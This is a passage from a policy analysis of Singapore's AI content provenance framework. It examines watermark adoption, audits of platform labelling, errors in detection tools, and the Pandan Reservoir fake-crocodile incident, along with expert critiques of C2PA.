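The clearest local case is Mediacorp, Singapore's national broadcaster, which also gave feedback on the framework. At the Content Authenticity Summit in May 2026, its head of AI strategy, Willy Tan, and Therese Quieta, an engineering head at CATOS, led a session on implementing Content Credentials in the newsroom (IPTC, 2026). According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, the session used a Mediacorp case study to discuss day-to-day editorial work.

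Neither account specifies whether Mediacorp signed photographs, video or both, whether it did so when a journalist shot the material or just before publication, or whether the signed items ever reached the public. It is also unclear whether Mediacorp used Provo. If it did, audiences would have needed the browser extension or similar software to read the full record. The case study is therefore evidence that a major newsroom has tried to fit signing into its work, but not that its viewers or readers can check the provenance of what it publishes.

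IMDA and the Foundation also thanked BIGO Technology, a live-streaming company, and Lazada, an online marketplace, for their feedback. Both are headquartered in Singapore. Giving feedback does not show that they adopted watermarks or provenance records, and it is unclear whether either company, or SPH Media, which publishes The Straits Times, attaches provenance information to content or shows it to users. This is a sizeable gap in the evidence, since these companies are among the local platforms and publishers whose support the framework called critical.

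### Did the framework cause any of this?

The framework probably did not prompt global companies to adopt provenance measures, since several of the main developments came before it. The framework refers to SynthID, Meta's Stable Signature and C2PA as existing technology, and TikTok joined C2PA about three weeks before the final text came out. The January draft was already public by then, but nothing suggests that it led to TikTok's decision.

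Companies' motives are clearer for text watermarks, because the two companies that introduced them in 2026 explained why. Anthropic wrote that it was acting "to comply with the EU AI Act", and OpenAI gave the same reason. The EU's marking duties took effect on 2 August 2026, despite an earlier proposal to delay them, with a transition period for systems already on the market. Around 190 organisations signed the accompanying code of practice. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg also links Anthropic's change to new rules in California.

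Anthropic said it rolled out its text watermark worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. In August it said it would keep evaluating other approaches, so the watermark on text generated in Singapore may depend on an engineering limitation rather than a voluntary commitment to users there. OpenAI could separate its users by region and applied its watermark by default only in the EU. ChatGPT users in Singapore, where the voluntary framework applies, did not get the default watermark.

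This comparison is somewhat unfair because the framework focused mainly on images, video and audio and did not specifically call for developers to watermark their models' output. For those media, legal pressure is harder to separate from other motives. OpenAI put SynthID on its images in May, before the EU duties applied, and said this would help people understand where media comes from, but it had known for some time that the duties were coming. Google says that signing the EU code fits work it was already doing, and complains that overlapping labels and legal disclosures could confuse people. It also has a commercial interest, because it markets detection to businesses for uses such as preventing insurance fraud. Meta described AI transparency as one of its priorities for the US midterm elections.

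None of these explanations from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google mentions Singapore. This does not prove that the framework had no influence, since a company might have credited it in a regional announcement or in private talks with IMDA. But the products were global, and the companies had stronger reasons to build them than a voluntary framework from one small market.

Government influence is more plausible at Mediacorp, which worked directly with CATOS, a state-funded centre, though the framework may not have been the cause. CATOS had signed its agreement with Adobe to explore provenance technology two weeks before IMDA published the final text, so the newsroom work and the framework may both have resulted from a policy the government had already adopted.

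## What independent tests, incidents and experts showed

The framework's first step is for platforms and other publishers to display provenance details. In 2025 and 2026, journalists tested whether large platforms did this by posting AI-generated images and videos on them. Even the best platforms left a third of the posts unlabelled.

### Labels on the large platforms

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a C2PA record, and posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. All eight stripped the record. Only YouTube gave any notice, placing the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers must click to see. One clip is a small sample, and Meta and Pinterest had promised to label AI-generated images but not video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would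 label AI-generated video but did not label this one.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

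The test was repeated in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved, but that results still depended on the generator, platform and device used for the upload.

Much of the variation comes from where each company puts the information, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a vocabulary for describing how a picture was made. Google, Meta and OpenAI all use it to declare that their output is AI-generated. But Meta writes the declaration in an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI write it inside C2PA records that follow different versions of the C2PA standard. The platforms don't all check the same places for the declaration.

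| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What helps explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Reads C2PA records but not Meta's field |
| Pinterest | 67% | Reads Meta's field and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled everything from OpenAI but missed images from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed images from Meta |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Seems to read Meta's field but not C2PA records |

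LinkedIn missed Meta's files and Pinterest missed Google's, which would explain why both scored 67% if each generator supplied about a third of the files. IPTC recommends that generators write the declaration in both the C2PA record and the ordinary metadata field. That looks like an easy fix, and it might let Instagram recognise Google's and OpenAI's images without reading C2PA records. But an ordinary metadata field has no signature, so anyone can change it.

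These were easy cases, because the testers used well-known generators and were not trying to fool the platforms. Someone who wants to deceive people can strip the metadata first or use a tool that adds none, so platforms probably label a smaller share of harmful fakes. But the March figures predate the EU and California rules that took effect in August, and platforms may have improved since.

It is unclear whether anyone has run a test like this from Singapore. Platforms probably read metadata in much the same way everywhere, but a local test would show whether they do. One journalist made and posted the 200 files in a few weeks, so IMDA could do the same at little cost and without any new law. Claire Wardle, a communications scholar at Cornell University, told Indicator that regulators need regular audits and cannot assume that a feature works just because a company has launched it.

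The framework also counts media outlets as publishers. IPTC, which monitors the metadata in news sites' images, checked a sample of lead images from Mothership, a Singapore news site, at the end of June 2026. None had a source or usage terms filled in, and the picture on one crime story had no C2PA record. A single sample from one site is weak evidence about Singapore's newsrooms in general.

### Errors in the checking tools

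A reader who sees no label can still upload the file to a checking tool. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports on a test of these tools that Indicator ran in August 2026 with the human rights organisation WITNESS. The test covered 13 companies with enough users to fall under California's new law, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe and Midjourney. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own AI tool.

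Google's check has also given wrong or confusing answers. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini in January whether a White House picture of an arrested activist in tears carried a SynthID watermark, and got inconsistent answers. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026) reports that Gemini mixed up its results when a user checked several images in one conversation. The chatbot that reports the result may be at fault, not the watermark. Lead Stories still regards a detected SynthID mark as a very strong indicator of AI use.

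False alarms are more worrying. In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector. The denials don't prove the detector wrong, since an aide or a phone's editing software could have used AI without the politician knowing. But if it was wrong, it gave people a reason to dismiss real photographs. The framework warns about false authenticity, but the chapter does not discuss this reverse problem.

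### The crocodile at Pandan Reservoir

The best-documented Singapore case began on 20 August 2026, when a landscaper working for a contractor of PUB, the national water agency, photographed the water at Pandan Reservoir and used AI to add a crocodile. He showed the picture to a colleague, it then reached his supervisor, and the supervisor sent it to a group of PUB staff, according to *В Сингапуре искали крокодила из-за ИИ-фото* (Belkin, 2026), a Russian summary of CNA's court report.

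PUB heard of a reported crocodile sighting at about 3pm (Lim, *Man, 30, to be charged over fake photo of crocodile sighting*, 2026). It ran the photo through AI-detection tools, but the results were inconclusive (CNA, *PUB says AI detection tools gave 'inconclusive' results*, 2026). PUB and the National Parks Board then searched for the animal, and the parks board hired a specialist to track it. Rowers and canoeists could not use the water for two days.

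The landscaper had used the AI tool a second time to convince his supervisor that the picture was real. *5 weeks’ jail for man who used AI to create fake image* (Chua, 2026) reports that he did not confess until someone from PUB discovered that his phone still held screenshots of his exchange with the AI tool. He had deleted the picture and the chat history but forgotten the screenshots. *Man pleads guilty after AI-generated crocodile image sparks search at Pandan Reservoir* (CNA, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty on 25 November and said he had made the image for amusement. On 3 December a court sentenced him to five weeks in jail.

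*Landscaper Used Gemini AI Twice to Fool Boss With Fake Crocodile Photo* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the man made the picture with Google's Gemini, and *Man charged over fake image of crocodile at Pandan Reservoir* (Tan, 2026) reports that the charge sheets accused him of deleting the Gemini app's history. The picture therefore very probably had a SynthID watermark when he saved it. It is unclear whether PUB or anyone else checked for the watermark in the Gemini app or looked for a C2PA record.

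Unlike a watermark check, general detection tools estimate from patterns in a picture whether AI made it, which is hard when most of the picture is a real photograph. When NewsGuard, which rates news sources, ran 45 images through five such tools, the tools did not all give the same result for 35 of them. PUB's inconclusive result is therefore unsurprising, and it is not evidence that watermarks failed.

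Provenance could have helped most on the first afternoon, when the picture reached the supervisor and then PUB. A positive SynthID result would have shown that Google's AI had generated or edited the picture, though not that the crocodile itself was AI-generated, since someone might have used Gemini to sharpen a genuine photo. But it would have been a good reason to question the landscaper and ask for his original photo at once. PUB might still have closed the reservoir for a few hours, which would have been sensible, but it could probably have avoided most of the search and the suspension.

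A negative result would have left PUB where it was, because forwarding the picture could have damaged the watermark.

This should have been a favourable case for watermarking, because an amateur used a major company's tool and apparently didn't try to remove the mark. If nobody checked for SynthID, the weak point was the framework's fourth step, teaching people to use verification tools. If PUB did check and found nothing, the watermark failed under ordinary conditions. PUB could help other agencies by saying whether it checked and what it found.

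The government's response mentioned neither technique. Fadli Fawzi, an MP, asked how agencies would verify information from the public as AI fakes become harder to spot. The minister replied on 9 September, in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Verifying AI deepfake images in public reports following fake crocodile sighting* (2026), that police may order a forensic examination when someone submits an edited photo to mislead the authorities. He also warned that offenders may face charges and urged people to rely on official sources. Forensics and prosecution help after the event, but an agency deciding whether to close a reservoir needs an answer within minutes.

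Yang Yinping, director of the state-funded research centre CATOS, has called deepfake detection a "cat-and-mouse game" and said provenance tools need to complement it, Marketing-Interactive reports. She also said people should stop relying on visible signs such as unnatural blinking.

### Whether labels would change what viewers believe

Labels would have less effect on some other fakes. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) reports an investigation that found about 500 TikTok videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia. The videos had more than 3 million views, an average of roughly 6,000 each. It is unclear how many carried AI labels, or why TikTok removed any. TikTok labelled only about a third of Indicator's uploads in March, so many of these videos could well have had no label.

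A label on such a video identifies the presenter as synthetic, which may make viewers more suspicious, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Many honest videos use AI presenters, and a real person could read the same script. A correction notice under POFMA, Singapore's online falsehoods law, addresses the claim itself.

Some evidence suggests that labels can work when people see them. According to The Washington Post, Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. This does not show whether someone scrolling through a feed would notice a label, let alone one in a description they have to open. It is also unclear how often viewers in Singapore notice labels or change their minds because of them.

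Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned after Indicator's second audit that inconsistent labels may have unexpected consequences for trust online. One plausible consequence is that people who get used to seeing AI labels will mistake an unlabelled fake for a real picture. If so, a platform that labels a third of its AI content might mislead some viewers more than one that labels nothing, though neither audit tested this.

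### Outside assessments

Few outside assessments deal with the provenance chapter itself. Favourable ones, such as the endorsements IMDA reported from its consultation, tend to cover the whole framework. It is unclear whether any policy institute or governance index has rated the chapter separately. Most of the assessments below concern labels, C2PA or voluntary commitments in general, and they apply to Singapore only to the extent that its approach relies on these measures.

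Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, uses the crocodile picture in *Why policing truth is no longer enough* (2026) to illustrate how hard it has become to determine what is real. He argues that fact-checking and AI labels are reaching their limits and that governments are increasingly focusing on the systems that spread harmful information. Singapore's government could reply that its online safety code for social media already does some of this. The picture is also an awkward example for his argument, because it reached PUB through a few work contacts, not through a platform's recommendations. Rules about how platforms spread content would not have stopped it.

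VICPA, a Singapore association for creative professionals, said that audiovisual works with generative AI elements should be labelled so that consumers know what they are viewing. Its comments appear in MS News' *‘Current sentiment is doom & gloom’*, an article on a dispute over AI in a PUB poster. A single label for any AI element would not separate light edits from wholly generated works, which the framework's third step is meant to do.

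David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its March results confirm that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He has an interest in legislation, but the figures largely support him, since the platforms in the test had all promised to label synthetic content. MDDI says the standards are still developing, but Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will.

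The ministry's caution has some independent support. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis of C2PA, includes the first mathematical analysis of the standard's core protocols. It concludes that the specifications fail to achieve their claimed security goals, and that C2PA may mislead users, platforms and policymakers who rely on it too early. It calls C2PA a promising idea that is not ready for high-stakes uses. This affects the framework's second step, secure implementation, because a company that carefully follows a flawed specification will reproduce its flaws.

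Quinn and the security researchers may both be right. Platforms could start showing C2PA records soon, as long as they present them as information about a file and not as proof that it is genuine. A law requiring this might make it happen sooner, but probably not immediately. When Indicator and WITNESS published their August test, California's law requiring companies to offer a detector had been in force for ten days, and more than half of the companies they examined still appeared to have none.
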